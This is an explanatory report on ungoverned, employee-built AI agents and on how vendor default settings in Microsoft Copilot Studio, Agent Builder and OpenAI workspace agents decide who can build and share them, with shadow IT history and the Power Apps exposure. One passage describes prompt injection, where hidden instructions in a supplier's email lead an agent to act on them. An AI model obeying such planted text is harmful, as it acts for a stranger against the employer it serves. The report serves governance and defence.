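# Permissive defaults and ungoverned self-built AI agents inside organizations

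## What self-built agents are and when they count as ungoverned

Self-built AI agents are programs that employees make for their own work. A language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox, filling in a form or changing a customer record, and other software carries them out. Making an agent used to take a developer. Now the office suites and chatbot subscriptions that employers already pay for include tools that build one from a plain description, and Microsoft tells customers they can have an agent "in just a few minutes" without coding skills.

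An agent is ungoverned when it lacks at least one of these: an inventory entry, a named current owner, a permissions review, and someone able to stop it. Some ungoverned agents break the employer's rules, but others break none because the employer's own settings allow them and nobody has checked the result.

### Agents and chatbots

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a paper on how to find unapproved agents on company laptops, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act. Its working definition of an agent is software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on something outside itself, such as files, a browser or a network service.

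A purchasing clerk who wants to chase late deliveries can paste a list of orders into a chatbot, get a draft email back and send it. With an agent, the clerk gives the instruction once. The model first outputs a request to search the order system. The surrounding program runs the search and returns the result to the model, which then outputs a request to email a supplier, and the program sends that email. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of another request. The clerk may see every step or none, which is why Ward (2026), in *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats*, treats unmonitored agents as a larger problem than unmonitored chatbots, because agents can query databases and modify production records with no human oversight.

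An agent also needs standing access to do any of this. *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*, from the law firm Reed Smith, summarizes guidance from government cyber agencies that describes each agent as having its own model, tools, permissions, data sources and memory. Those permissions stay in place until someone removes them, whereas a chatbot conversation ends when the user closes the window.

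Vendors use the word "agent" more loosely. In Microsoft's *Create a declarative agent*, an agent can consist only of written instructions, in which case its replies come from the model's general knowledge. Such an agent is a chatbot and fails the third part of Canale and Soulis's definition. It appears in the same menus as agents that can send mail, so a count of "agents" in a vendor's product can include both kinds.

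### How an office worker builds one

A human resources coordinator who answers the same questions about parental leave every week could build an agent to answer them if the company pays for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Microsoft's *Build your first agent with Agent Builder* describes the process in five steps. The coordinator clicks "New agent" and describes the agent's purpose in ordinary words. The builder asks a few questions and, according to Microsoft's technical documentation, fills in the name, description and instructions during the conversation. The instructions can be up to 8,000 characters long, or more than a thousand words.

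Next, the coordinator can attach up to 20 knowledge sources, including public websites and folders and files on SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared documents. With a paid Copilot add-on, the agent can also draw on the coordinator's Teams chats and Outlook email. The add-on also makes connectors available, which are ready-made links that let an agent read from or act in another system, such as a personnel database. The coordinator can choose only connectors that are turned on in the company's tenant, its separate account and data space in Microsoft's cloud. Turning one on requires an administrator, someone authorized to change settings for the whole tenant.

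The coordinator can try the agent out in a test pane next to the form, then presses "Create" and chooses whether to keep it private, share it with particular people or groups, or open it to the whole organization. The coordinator completes all five steps without involving anyone else.

Microsoft's *Overview of Copilot Studio agent builder* directs users of this simple builder to the full Copilot Studio, a larger tool, for agents that take actions in outside services. This is unlikely to stop a determined amateur, since Microsoft's *Quickstart* for Copilot Studio describes it as a no-code product that also needs no data scientists or developers.

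OpenAI's equivalent works in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the maker (the employee who builds the agent) describes a task, reviews a draft plan, and adds files and apps such as Google Drive or Slack. The maker may also add an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. When publishing the agent, the maker can keep it private, open it to anyone in the organization with the link, or list it in the organization's directory. The maker can also set the agent to run unattended, either on a schedule or when another program starts it.

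Much depends on defaults, the values that settings have until someone changes them. For example, an agent in ChatGPT asks before it writes to a connected app because the default for such actions is "Always ask". For some apps, the agent's maker can change this to "Never ask".

People build their own agents for mostly ordinary reasons. Kopper, Fürstenau and colleagues (2018), in *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT*, found in the research literature that departments build their own systems when they see the IT department as too slow, too expensive or too restrictive, and that the usual gain is in individual employees' productivity. Agents fit that pattern. OpenAI, which sells such agents, suggests using them to review sales leads, summarize support requests and generate reports in *Scale your team with workspace agents*. Its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes the company's own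 sales staff using one that gathers call notes and drafts follow-up emails in the representative's inbox. Independent measurements of how much time AI saves are mixed, at least for programmers. Canale and Soulis cite one controlled experiment in which a well-defined task went 55.8% faster, and a randomized trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer. They add, sensibly, that expert speed is not what matters here. The relevant change is that the cost of producing a small, good-enough tool for oneself has fallen close to zero.

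### Where self-built agents run

The coordinator's agent runs in the vendor's cloud, inside the employer's tenant. So do Copilot Studio agents, ChatGPT workspace agents, and custom GPTs, the older kind of tailored ChatGPT that OpenAI kept available when it introduced workspace agents. The employer has a contract with the vendor, and its administrators have some controls, though they may not use them. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* reports that administrators on the larger ChatGPT plans can decide which groups create and share agents, and that an organization can monitor agents and pause them if something goes wrong.

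Other agents run on employees' work computers. Some are products, such as the coding agents Claude Code and Codex or the Cowork mode of Claude Desktop. An employee who installs one and adds instructions, MCP servers and scheduled jobs soon has an agent that exists on no other machine. Canale and Soulis sort the agents and related software on company computers into nine classes, from signed, packaged applications to scripts of a few dozen lines that call a model in a loop and run commands. A home-made script of this kind has no installer or product name, so it won't appear in a list of installed software. It has all the access rights of the person who runs it, as does an MCP server on the same machine. These agents can also create more tools, including scripts and automations that call a model themselves.

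An agent may also run in an employee's personal account. The employer then doesn't control the tenant or, if the employee works from a home computer, the device. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about this in September 2026. IT Pro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* reports that a consumer AI service may store or retain company information, or use it to improve the service, unless particular privacy controls are in place. These locations can overlap, since a script on a company laptop may well reach its model through a private account.

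### Four tests of a governed agent

The four tests bring together things that security agencies ask for separately. An agent has to pass all of them.

The agent must be listed in an inventory that somebody maintains, with its owner, permissions and status. This is because an organization can understand and manage its cyber risk only if it has accounted for its assets, according to NCSC's *Asset management*. A record that the software creates automatically is a start, but it is closer to a log than to an inventory if nobody maintains it.

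A governed agent must have a named owner who still works at the organization. The NCSC wants a human to be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it has, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Listing a former employee as the owner does not meet that demand.

Someone must have reviewed the agent's permissions, and the reviewer should not be the maker. The review takes more than reading the agent's description. For example, OpenAI lets makers constrain a connector so that the agent can't search email for the word "confidential". The constraint limits what the agent can search for but doesn't filter the results, so a different, permitted search can still return an email containing the word. A maker could easily miss that. OpenAI advises administrators to audit configurations regularly if they let makers publish agents that run on the makers' own credentials.

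Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that the NCSC asks for an emergency shutdown capability so that an organization can "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. In practice this test depends on the others, since an administrator who can shut agents down still has to know which one to stop.

An agent that fails a test may still be harmless, and many ungoverned agents presumably just answer routine questions, such as those about parental leave. But the organization has no way to tell which ones are harmless. NCSC's *Shadow IT*, 2023 guidance on technology outside the IT department's view, makes this point about unknown systems in general: "There might not be a risk, there might be a critical risk."

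### Unapproved and ungoverned are different things

Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, an insurer's policy allows staff to use only the AI tools on an approved list. A claims analyst writes a short script that sends customer complaints to a model through a private account, sorts them by urgency and files the results. The script breaks the policy. It isn't on any list, no record names its owner, and nobody has reviewed it. The analyst can stop it, but no one else at the company knows it exists.

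For the second case, suppose the coordinator has rebuilt the parental-leave agent in Copilot Studio, with a connector that lets it enter leave dates in the personnel system, and has shared it with the whole company. The company bought the software, the administrators left the builder on, and the connector was available, so the coordinator has broken no rule. The agent's entry in Microsoft's systems shows who made it, and an administrator could switch it off. But nobody maintains an inventory that includes it, and no one except the coordinator has considered whether it should be able to write to personnel records. It therefore fails two of the four tests, and failing any one is enough for an agent to count as ungoverned.

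Shadow IT usually means technology that people use for work without the IT department's approval, and shadow AI is the same thing for AI tools. The analyst's script is a clear example, but if approval is the criterion, the coordinator's agent doesn't qualify, because the IT department approved the platform and left its agent-building function open. Academic definitions give nearly the same result. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), a review of 107 studies, defines shadow IT as unofficial IT that a department runs covertly. The coordinator used official software as the vendor intended and hid nothing.

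Kopper and colleagues define shadow IT as systems that exist "without alignment with or awareness of" the IT organization, and IT is unaware of the coordinator's agent. The agent does not fit their opposite category, "business-managed IT", either. That category covers systems that a department runs openly while the relevant managers know of them, monitor them and enforce controls. They allow for borderline cases between covert and overt, and the permitted but unexamined agent is one. The NCSC's 2023 guidance uses a broader definition, "unknown assets", which arguably includes the agent. Its 2026 description of shadow AI, as given in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, is AI outside an organization's approved systems and processes, and it is unclear whether the agent meets that description.

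The label matters because the same remedies do not work for both agents. The insurer can remind the analyst of the policy, offer an approved tool, or search its laptops for connections to model providers. Reminding the coordinator of the policy would change nothing, because the coordinator already follows it. A laptop search would not find the coordinator's agent either. Canale and Soulis exclude agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud from their detector's scope because such agents leave no trace on the machine. Asking people about covert use may also miss agents like the coordinator's. Participants from 27 organizations in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study, described widespread unapproved chatbot use but no unapproved agents, which may not mean that their organizations had no ungoverned ones.

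Some employers encourage staff to build agents. The help desk of Union County, North Carolina, publishes *Build your own agent with Microsoft 365 Copilot* for county staff, and the University of Texas at Austin publishes *Creating Agents with M365 Copilot (Copilot Studio Lite)*, which covers both building and sharing. Whether the resulting agents are ungoverned depends on what the organization does afterwards. Microsoft, which sells both the builder and a security product for monitoring the agents people build with it, acknowledges that no-code platforms let non-technical users deploy agents "without centralized security review or controls in place". In the case of the analyst's script, the insurer can at least point to a rule and the person who broke it. Several people helped make the leave agent possible by buying the software, leaving the builder on and making the connector available,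 but only the coordinator made any decisions about the agent itself.

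## Earlier tools that employees adopted or built without the IT department

Office workers wrote software for themselves long before they could build agents, mostly in spreadsheets. A budget workbook with formulas, links to other files and a few macros is a program, even if the accountant who made it wouldn't call it one. Researchers call such workbooks, along with home-made databases and small scripts, end-user computing.

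### Spreadsheets

Most working spreadsheets seem to contain mistakes. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii compiled audits that researchers and accounting firms had published since 1995, and about nine in ten of the audited spreadsheets had at least one error. The figure is rough because the audits covered only about a hundred spreadsheets in total and used different definitions of an error.

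JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on the credit trades known as the "London Whale". The bank's own investigation, published in 2013, describes a model for estimating how much the portfolio could lose on a bad day. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data between them. One formula divided the difference between two rates by their sum, when it was meant to divide by their average. This halved the result and made the portfolio look safer than it was. The error did not cause the trades. The spreadsheets were no secret, and the bank's model reviewers had approved the model without noticing the error.

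Klotz and colleagues cite research in which users rated their own applications more highly than other people's and also performed better with them. This makes sense because the maker knows what the tool is for and where it breaks, while a colleague who inherits it does not. The same review lists dependence on one or a few employees, often with little documentation, as a recurring weakness of shadow IT.

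### How much shadow IT there is

In its introduction, the review by Klotz and colleagues states that chief information officers (CIOs) vastly underestimate the extent of shadow IT, citing a 2015 CIO.com article. Canale and Soulis mistakenly write that the review "concludes" this. The CIO.com article, also published by TechCentral.ie as *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015), reports a study by the network equipment company Cisco.

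Cisco analyzed network traffic at large companies that used its cloud consumption service between January 2013 and July 2015. According to Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma*, IT departments estimated that their companies used 51 cloud services on average, and the traffic showed 730. The same post advises CIOs to start by commissioning a Cisco Cloud Assessment. A count of services also doesn't measure how much anyone relied on each one. Cisco later published a larger gap, with 91 services estimated and 1,120 found. CIO Dive reports that a Forrester analyst disagreed and put shadow IT at closer to 30% to 40%, though a percentage is hard to compare with a count. IT heads probably undercount, but the claim that they vastly undercount is based on one vendor's customers more than a decade ago.

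Other figures in the academic literature have similar origins. Klotz and colleagues cite an article on a data center trade site for the claim that 80% of employees use unapproved software. A newer review of 67 studies, *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, puts shadow IT adoption at 41% in 2022 and possibly 75% by 2027. Those numbers match a forecast by the analyst firm Gartner that Canale and Soulis quote from the press.

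The review by Klotz and colleagues collects several smaller studies. In one, four of nine organizations had no IT policy that covered shadow IT. In another, 80% of the employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so. In a laboratory experiment, people who used a shadow system and people who did not found the official system equally useful. The researchers doubt that improving the official system would stop people from using the other one. Each finding comes from a single study, and much of the field relies on interviews and case descriptions. Still, the findings suggest that even before agents, deliberate evasion explained only part of shadow IT.

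### What happened to 27 shadow systems

Canale and Soulis also cite a study of what happened to 27 shadow systems after their organizations found them. The researchers interviewed makers, users, IT managers and consultants, mostly in 2015 and 2016, about systems in medium-sized and large organizations headquartered in Germany or Switzerland.

The organizations replaced eleven of the systems and shut down four without a replacement. Of the twelve that survived, the IT department took over four. The other eight stayed with the business units that had built or bought them, but IT now knew about them.

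Nearly all the systems that disappeared had both weak or outdated technology and a problem with the people around them, such as a bankrupt supplier or only one employee who understood how everything worked. At an IT services firm, an employee had built an Access database for planning the firm's own systems. Its data structure was chaotic, only its maker could run it, and its unreliable data contributed to serious planning failures or near-failures. Other replacements were more hostile, but this firm had the maker work on the new system, which made them willing to share what they knew.

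Organizations tended to keep systems that worked well, and who ran them afterwards depended partly on how strict the organization's IT policies were. One bank with strict policies moved a popular market data system to its IT department. At another bank, the IT department wanted to control the marketing unit's customer database, but marketing refused and kept developing it with an outside consultant. The IT department added the database to its register of applications but gained little else.

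Widely used systems were also less likely to disappear. Only two of the eight did, presumably because other work had come to depend on the rest. If the same holds for agents, they are easiest to remove before they become widely used.

Most of the study's cases rest on one person's account, and all of them concern systems that somebody found and was willing to discuss, which is hard to avoid in an interview study. Shadow systems that nobody noticed may have turned out quite differently.

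### The Power Apps exposure of 2021

The human resources coordinator's leave agent has a closer precedent in Power Apps, Microsoft's product for building business applications with little code. Its portals feature let business units publish websites for customers, suppliers or staff. In 2021, hundreds of these portals were found to be exposing about 38 million records to the public. Several government bodies had reviewed the security of their portals without noticing the exposure.

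A portal stores its data in tables, and the tables' permissions blocked anonymous visitors by default. To display records on the website, the maker created a list, which pulls rows from a table. The fault was that lists ignored the table's permissions unless the maker also switched on "Enable Table Permissions" for the list, and that setting was off by default.

This alone did not make the list public. But makers commonly needed other programs to read the list, and they turned on a data feed to allow it. With the feed on and the permission switch still off, anyone on the internet could add a few characters to the portal's address and read the whole list without a password. The two switches were on different tabs of the list's settings. Microsoft's documentation warned about this combination, but makers who didn't read it would have missed the warning.

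*By Design* (2021) describes how UpGuard, which sells security services, found the first open portal on May 24, 2021. UpGuard then searched for others and found more than a thousand open lists on a few hundred portals. It reported the problem to Microsoft on June 24. Microsoft closed the case five days later, having "determined that this behavior is considered to be by design."

UpGuard then notified 47 affected organizations itself. Indiana's portals exposed contact-tracing data on about 750,000 people. The trucking company J.B. Hunt exposed more than 250,000 records with what looked like US Social Security numbers. Microsoft had made the same mistake in its own portals, one of which listed the email addresses and employee IDs of 332,000 people on its payroll system.

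The portals ran in Microsoft's cloud, so customers had to ask Microsoft for the logs showing who had read the data. Indiana's health department got its logs and confirmed that nobody except UpGuard had accessed the records. Nobody in Indiana had chosen the setting at fault, but the department's chief information officer signed a document accepting that the state had misconfigured its portal.

Microsoft's first answer was reasonable in that some portal data, such as the addresses of vaccination sites, should be public, and the product worked as documented. UpGuard agreed that this was not strictly a software vulnerability. But carelessness is a poor explanation when dozens of organizations, including the vendor, make the same mistake. The security company Zenity points out a safer way to allow public data in *The Microsoft Power Apps Portal Data Leak Revisited*. Microsoft could have required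 makers to give anonymous visitors explicit permission to read a list, so that a list would be public only if its maker chose to publish it.

Microsoft changed the product that summer, much as it had backed down in 2019 when customers objected to employees buying its software without IT. It released a tool that finds open lists and turned table permissions on by default in new portals. Zenity, which sells security for low-code software and agents, tested the fix and found that users could no longer save a list in Microsoft's interface with the feed on and permissions off. Zenity could still set that combination through a programming interface, but the feed then returned an error instead of the data. The block also applied to existing lists, which risked breaking applications that relied on the old behavior.

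The new default closed one route to exposure, but makers could still grant too much access by other means. *1.1 Million UK NHS Employee Records Exposed From Microsoft Power Pages Misconfiguration* (Jackson, 2024) reports that in September 2024 the security company AppOmni found more than a million records of National Health Service (NHS) staff open to the internet through Power Pages, the successor to Power Apps portals. An NHS service provider had set the permissions insecurely. *Threat Actors Actively Targeting Financial Services Firms via Microsoft Power Pages Misconfiguration*, an alert from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, describes a group that looks for badly configured sites, copies their data and demands a ransom.

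### Amazon's change to S3

Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a change in the same direction to S3, its online storage service, where customers keep files in containers called buckets. New buckets had always been private, so this was not quite a reversal, but a customer could easily make one public by accident with a badly written access rule.

In 2018 the company added a setting called Block Public Access, which overrides such rules. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*, the setting is meant to prevent exposure through "a simple mistake or misunderstanding". AWS turned it on by default for buckets that customers created by hand on its website, but not for those created by scripts or other software. AWS's *Heads-Up* announced that this would change in April 2023 and noted that the setting had "long been recommended". AWS had applied the new default in all its regions by the end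 of that month.

A customer who tries to make a new bucket public now gets an error message unless they have first removed the block, which takes a separate permission. AWS left existing buckets as they were, so customers still had to check their old ones. Microsoft's fix also covered lists that were already exposed.

Both companies still allowed public access but added a step to get it. Neither had to train users or find out who had built what. The change mainly inconvenienced customers who needed public access, and AWS believed that most applications did not need it.

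### Whether agents are different

In *Shadow AI Is Exposing the Same Failures Teams Have Ignored For Years*, the consultant Arko-Adjei (2026) treats workplace AI in general as a continuation of earlier workarounds such as password sharing, unauthorized cloud storage and personal devices, which employees also turned to when official controls slowed them down. The article is an opinion piece without data, but its account of people's motives agrees with the research on shadow IT. However, an agent might do things that a spreadsheet or a storage bucket cannot, even if employees build it for the same reasons they built earlier tools.

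Canale and Soulis argue that agents will make shadow IT grow faster than earlier technologies did, partly because agents on employees' computers have the rights of the person who runs them. Running with the user's rights is well documented but not new. An Excel macro can also open, change or delete files with the rights of whoever runs it, and companies have used macros for decades. Permissions are more complicated for agents that run in a vendor's cloud, and some of these act with their maker's rights no matter who is using them.

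The stronger argument that agents differ in kind from earlier tools is that they choose their actions. A macro follows the steps its author wrote, so a reviewer can read them and predict fairly well what it will do. An agent's next step depends on how the model interprets the text it receives, including text from strangers. If a supplier's email contains hidden instructions, the purchasing clerk's agent may follow them. Canale and Soulis cite benchmark tests in which agents followed planted instructions in a substantial share of cases. An ordinary formula isn't vulnerable to a comparable attack because it treats the contents of a cell as data.

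There is also some evidence that agents increasingly act rather than just look things up. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 tools made for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, in which tools that change something, rather than read or analyze it, rose from 27% to 65% of usage. Software development accounted for 90% of MCP server downloads, so the trend may reflect how programmers use agents more than how human resources coordinators do.

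Building software has also become easier, continuing a trend that began with spreadsheets and low-code products. In a 2026 McKinsey survey that Canale and Soulis quote from the trade press, nearly a third of respondents said their organization had decided against buying a software product because it could build one with coding agents. The survey covers only stated intentions, but there is also evidence of actual use, since GitHub's coding agent produced more than a million proposed code changes in its first five months.

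The boldest claim is that agents will create further agents, which will create more in turn, with no employee involved. Unlike spreadsheets, some of the scripts that agents write call a model themselves. It is unclear whether this happens often enough to matter in an ordinary company. Canale and Soulis model such growth mathematically but know of no measurement of the rate it depends on, and they call the mechanism "plausible but unmeasured".

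## How default settings decide who can build and share an agent

The human resources coordinator could build the leave agent because nobody had restricted any of the settings that might have prevented it. Those settings control who can build an agent, which part of the company's cloud account holds it, what it can connect to and who it can be shared with. An administrator who never opens the settings pages in effect accepts the vendor's defaults. The coordinator built the agent twice, first in Microsoft's simple Agent Builder and later in Copilot Studio, which have different defaults.

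### Who may build

In the administrators' control panel for Microsoft 365, the "User access" setting controls who can use agents. The options are all users (the default), no users, and specific users or groups.

The same setting controls who can create agents. In February 2026, a customer asked on Microsoft's community site how to let everyone use agents but only some people build them. Microsoft (2026) replied that there was no supported way to do this, because the two are "currently coupled" under one control. Another customer wrote that many organizations would want to train people before letting them build. Microsoft answered in March that it had announced no plans to separate the permissions. As of that reply, a company that wanted 3,000 employees to use one well-tested agent for travel expenses also had to let all 3,000 build their own.

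Copilot Studio gives administrators little control over building agents but more over sharing them. Microsoft's security FAQ for the product states, "You can't disable agent creation." An administrator can, however, turn off publishing for the whole tenant or block the channels people would use to chat with an agent. The coordinator could then still build the leave agent, but colleagues couldn't use it.

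The "Copilot Studio authors" setting, which exists for companies that pay by usage, adds people who can build agents but doesn't block anyone else. Customers often mistake it for a limit, so Microsoft has a troubleshooting article about it. Someone outside the chosen group can still get in with a Copilot Studio licence, a trial licence or, like the coordinator, a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. An administrator could enter a group of ten trained builders and wrongly believe that only those ten can build.

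### Which environment holds the agent

Copilot Studio belongs to Power Platform, the same family of low-code products as Power Apps. Power Platform divides a tenant into environments, each with its own agents, apps, data and access rules. According to Microsoft's *Introduction to environments*, the system creates a default environment in every tenant and automatically gives all users the Maker role, which lets them build things there.

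Microsoft's *Opt-out of automatic license-based user roles management* describes how an administrator can stop Power Platform from assigning roles based on users' licences. The administrator files a support ticket, and the change is permanent. However, users of the default environment still receive the Environment Maker role after the opt-out, so it is largely ineffective for removing that role. The page dates from 2024, but Microsoft's 2026 documentation still describes the role as automatic.

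Over time, the default environment fills up with whatever employees build. Microsoft's *Personal Developer Environments* reports that the company's own default environment had accumulated tens of thousands of workflows and apps. Because everything was in one place, the IT department could hardly set different data rules for different teams, and any single rule was too loose for some makers or too strict for others. By April 2025, the department had switched to giving each maker a personal environment, and it now has more than 100,000 of these environments. The system deletes any Copilot agent it finds outside an approved environment.

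Customers can use environment routing to send makers to personal environments when they open Copilot Studio. Microsoft classes routing as a premium feature and leaves it off by default. Makers land in the default environment if routing is off, if no routing rule covers them, or if the system fails to create a personal environment. Makers routed to a personal environment can still switch to another one.

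Routing would have put the leave agent in a personal environment, where makers can initially share an agent with up to five individuals but not with security groups, so the coordinator could have tried the agent out with a few colleagues but not released it to the whole company. Microsoft reports that more than 4,500 customers have adopted personal environments. Without the total number of customers, that figure doesn't show how many still rely on the default environment.

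### What the agent may connect to

In Agent Builder, the coordinator could choose only connectors that an administrator had turned on. In Copilot Studio, "every connector is available to every maker" by default, according to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*. The second leave agent could therefore write to the personnel system without anyone in IT deciding that it should.

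Administrators can narrow the choice with data policies, which sort connectors into three groups called Business, Non-business and Blocked. No agent can use a blocked connector. An agent can use Business or Non-business connectors but not both, because combining them would let data pass between the two groups. If the company put its personnel system in Business and a public survey tool in Non-business, the leave agent could write to personnel records or collect survey answers, but not both.

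When Microsoft adds a new connector, it goes into the policy's default group. Microsoft sets this group to Non-business, so makers can use the connector until an administrator decides otherwise. For the default environment, Microsoft recommends changing the default group to Blocked, so that makers can't use new connectors until an administrator has reviewed them.

Data policies can't block every connector. The Outlook email connector is exempt, and it lets makers send, delete and reply to messages in any mailbox they can access. Microsoft suggests using rules on the company's mail server instead.

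By default, Microsoft also lets makers add event triggers unless a data policy blocks them. These triggers start an agent when something happens elsewhere, without a person prompting it. Power Platform connections can also cross company boundaries by default if the employee has valid credentials for the other organization's tenant.

Until 2025, a data policy might have had no effect on agents. Microsoft's *Configure data loss prevention policies for copilots*, an older version of the documentation, states that enforcement for copilots, as Microsoft then called these agents, was off by default in all tenants. Even if an administrator blocked a connector, makers could still use it in their agents until the administrator also turned on enforcement with PowerShell commands. Microsoft (2025) announced that customers would no longer need this extra step. Microsoft has enforced the policies in all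 tenants since early 2025, and it has withdrawn the exemptions that some agents had. The change has no effect in a company that has never written a data policy.

### Who may receive the agent

Microsoft preselects the sharing option "Only you" for a new agent made in Agent Builder. If the maker changes this to "Anyone in your organization", the agent's link works for everyone in the tenant.

In October 2025, Microsoft gave administrators a control over these organization-wide links. Microsoft (2025) told them in advance that "existing behavior remains unchanged" by default. itelio's *Microsoft Copilot Studio*, which reposts the announcement, gives October 23 as the release date and lists "All users" as the default. Microsoft's documentation still listed "All users (default)" in June 2026, so every maker could still share with the whole organization unless an administrator had changed the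 setting.

The strictest option, "No users", blocks organization-wide links, but makers can still share agents with specific people, security groups and Teams teams. Some of those groups and teams presumably include a large part of the company.

Accounts differ on what happens to already shared agents when an administrator tightens the sharing setting. Topedia's *Admins can now restrict who can share Copilot Studio Lite agents*, a systems engineer's post from the time of the release, shows colleagues getting an error message when they open such an agent. Microsoft's 2026 documentation says these agents remain accessible until someone changes their sharing option. Microsoft may have changed the behavior in between. In both accounts, the maker has to pick a permitted sharing option before updating the agent.

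Sharing an agent can also share files. If the coordinator shares the leave agent with named colleagues, Agent Builder can give them access to the SharePoint files the agent uses, if the coordinator has the right to share those files. Without that added access, the agent answers each person only from documents that person can already open. If the coordinator later removes a colleague from the agent, the colleague keeps any file access that came with it.

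Microsoft's *Submit agent to the Agent Store from Agent Builder* describes another sharing process, introduced in May 2026, in which an administrator must approve an agent before it appears in the organization's catalog. Updates to the catalog version also need approval. But the maker still controls a separate, shared version and can change it at any time. The same agent can therefore reach all employees through either an approved catalog entry or a link that nobody has checked. The catalog makes the agent easier to find, but posting a link in an all-staff channel would make it nearly as easy.

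The October 2025 control covers only agents built in Agent Builder, so it doesn't affect the second leave agent. A new agent in Copilot Studio is also private, but its maker can share it with everyone in the organization after seeing a warning. Microsoft is stricter about apps on the same platform. By default, makers can't share an app with "Everyone", and Microsoft recommends keeping that setting, partly because the group includes every guest who has ever signed in to the tenant. The coordinator could therefore share a leave agent with the whole organization alone, but would have needed an administrator's help to share a leave app with "Everyone".

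### Defaults that Microsoft has tightened

Microsoft has also tightened several permissive defaults, including two in Copilot Studio in 2024. By default, new agents now require people to sign in, and makers no longer have access to transcripts, the records of what people asked and what the agent answered.

Both changes matter for the leave agent. If it didn't require sign-in, anyone with the link could question it, including people outside the company. Access to transcripts could have shown the coordinator which colleagues were asking about parental leave, perhaps before they had told their managers.

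Under the default sign-in option, people can use an agent only in Teams, SharePoint, Power Apps or Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its maker can still select "No authentication", unless an administrator has blocked that choice with a data policy. An agent is now open to strangers only if its maker chooses to allow it, whereas makers in the Power Apps exposure of 2021 published data without meaning to.

The default for connectors is similarly cautious. An agent uses the access rights of the person talking to it, unless its maker switches it to maker credentials, which give it the maker's own rights. In 2025, Microsoft began requiring consent to share an agent with another maker, to reduce accidental disclosure.

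Copilot Studio also scans each agent before publication and warns makers if they have turned off sign-in, switched to maker credentials or shared the agent with everyone in the organization. Microsoft says it does this because makers can change these defaults "without knowing the risk". The warning comes while the change is still easy to undo. But Microsoft's overview of its security controls describes it as an alert for makers, and a maker who has just opened the agent to the whole company probably did so on purpose and is unlikely to stop because of a warning. The warning also isn't a permissions review, because no second person looks at the agent.

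Most of the tightened defaults limit what an agent reveals and to whom. They protect against outsiders and against colleagues who would otherwise use the maker's access. They do little to limit how many employees can build agents or how widely they can share them inside the company, and the defaults for both remain permissive.

### How OpenAI's defaults compare

OpenAI's default for building agents was more cautious, at least for large customers. It launched workspace agents turned off by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, so an administrator had to enable them. It also has separate permissions for running agents, building them, publishing them to the organization's directory, and publishing agents that use shared or personal connections. A company can therefore let all its staff run agents but let only trained people build them, which is the separation Microsoft's customer asked for in February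 2026.

OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the defaults for ChatGPT Business or specify which of the four permissions are on once an Enterprise administrator enables the feature. For custom GPTs, OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* shows administrators where to control creation and sharing but doesn't give the default settings for those controls.

| Product | Who can build by default | Who can share by default | Connectors at the start |
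|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Builder | All users | New agents are private; all users can share with the whole organization | Only those an administrator has turned on |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Users with a suitable licence; all users have the Maker role in the default environment | New agents are private; makers can share with everyone after a warning | All available unless a data policy restricts them |
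| OpenAI workspace agents, Enterprise | Nobody until an administrator enables the feature (position at launch) | Nobody until then; publishing has its own permission | Default not stated; administrators choose which apps are available |
| OpenAI workspace agents, Business | Default not stated | Default not stated | Default not stated |
| OpenAI custom GPTs, Enterprise | Default not stated | Default not stated | Default not stated |

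The two companies also differ on agents that start by themselves. Microsoft lets makers add event triggers unless a policy forbids it. OpenAI's comparable feature, scheduled tasks that start when something happens in a connected app, is off by default in Enterprise workspaces. Makers can relax OpenAI's "Always ask" default for some apps, but according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, administrators can still set workspace-wide limits on what an agent's actions may contain.

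OpenAI looks stricter in this comparison, but mainly for one plan and based on its launch settings, which it can change later. Anthropic, Google and Salesforce also sell agent builders to businesses, and their defaults may differ from those of either company.

### Why defaults tend to stay as they are

An open default would matter less if most administrators changed it. Research on defaults in general suggests that many people don't. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with a total of 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default increased how often people chose it by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. An effect of that size means that if half of a group would choose an option when it isn't the default, about 77% would choose it when it is. The results varied a good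 deal. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the option.

One explanation is that keeping Microsoft's defaults takes no effort, while changing them can take a lot. Microsoft rates setting up data policies for agents as "medium" effort, because security staff, platform engineers and makers have to agree on how to sort the connectors. Opting out of automatic roles requires a support ticket, and environment routing requires premium licences.

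People also read a default as advice. The meta-analysis found larger effects when participants took the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. An administrator who reads Microsoft's statement that "By default, agents are secure" might reasonably conclude that the settings are best left alone, even though Microsoft's defaults don't always match its advice. The company advises customers to block new connectors in the default environment and encourages them to consider routing, but it has made neither the default. Before 2023, AWS's default settings for storage buckets also differed from its advice.

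Administrators also don't know about some settings. Experiments may understate this problem, because participants usually have the choice in front of them. The October 2025 sharing control came with a notice to administrators, and nothing changed for those who missed the notice. The "Copilot Studio authors" setting is arguably worse, because an administrator who misreads it has no reason to look for another setting.

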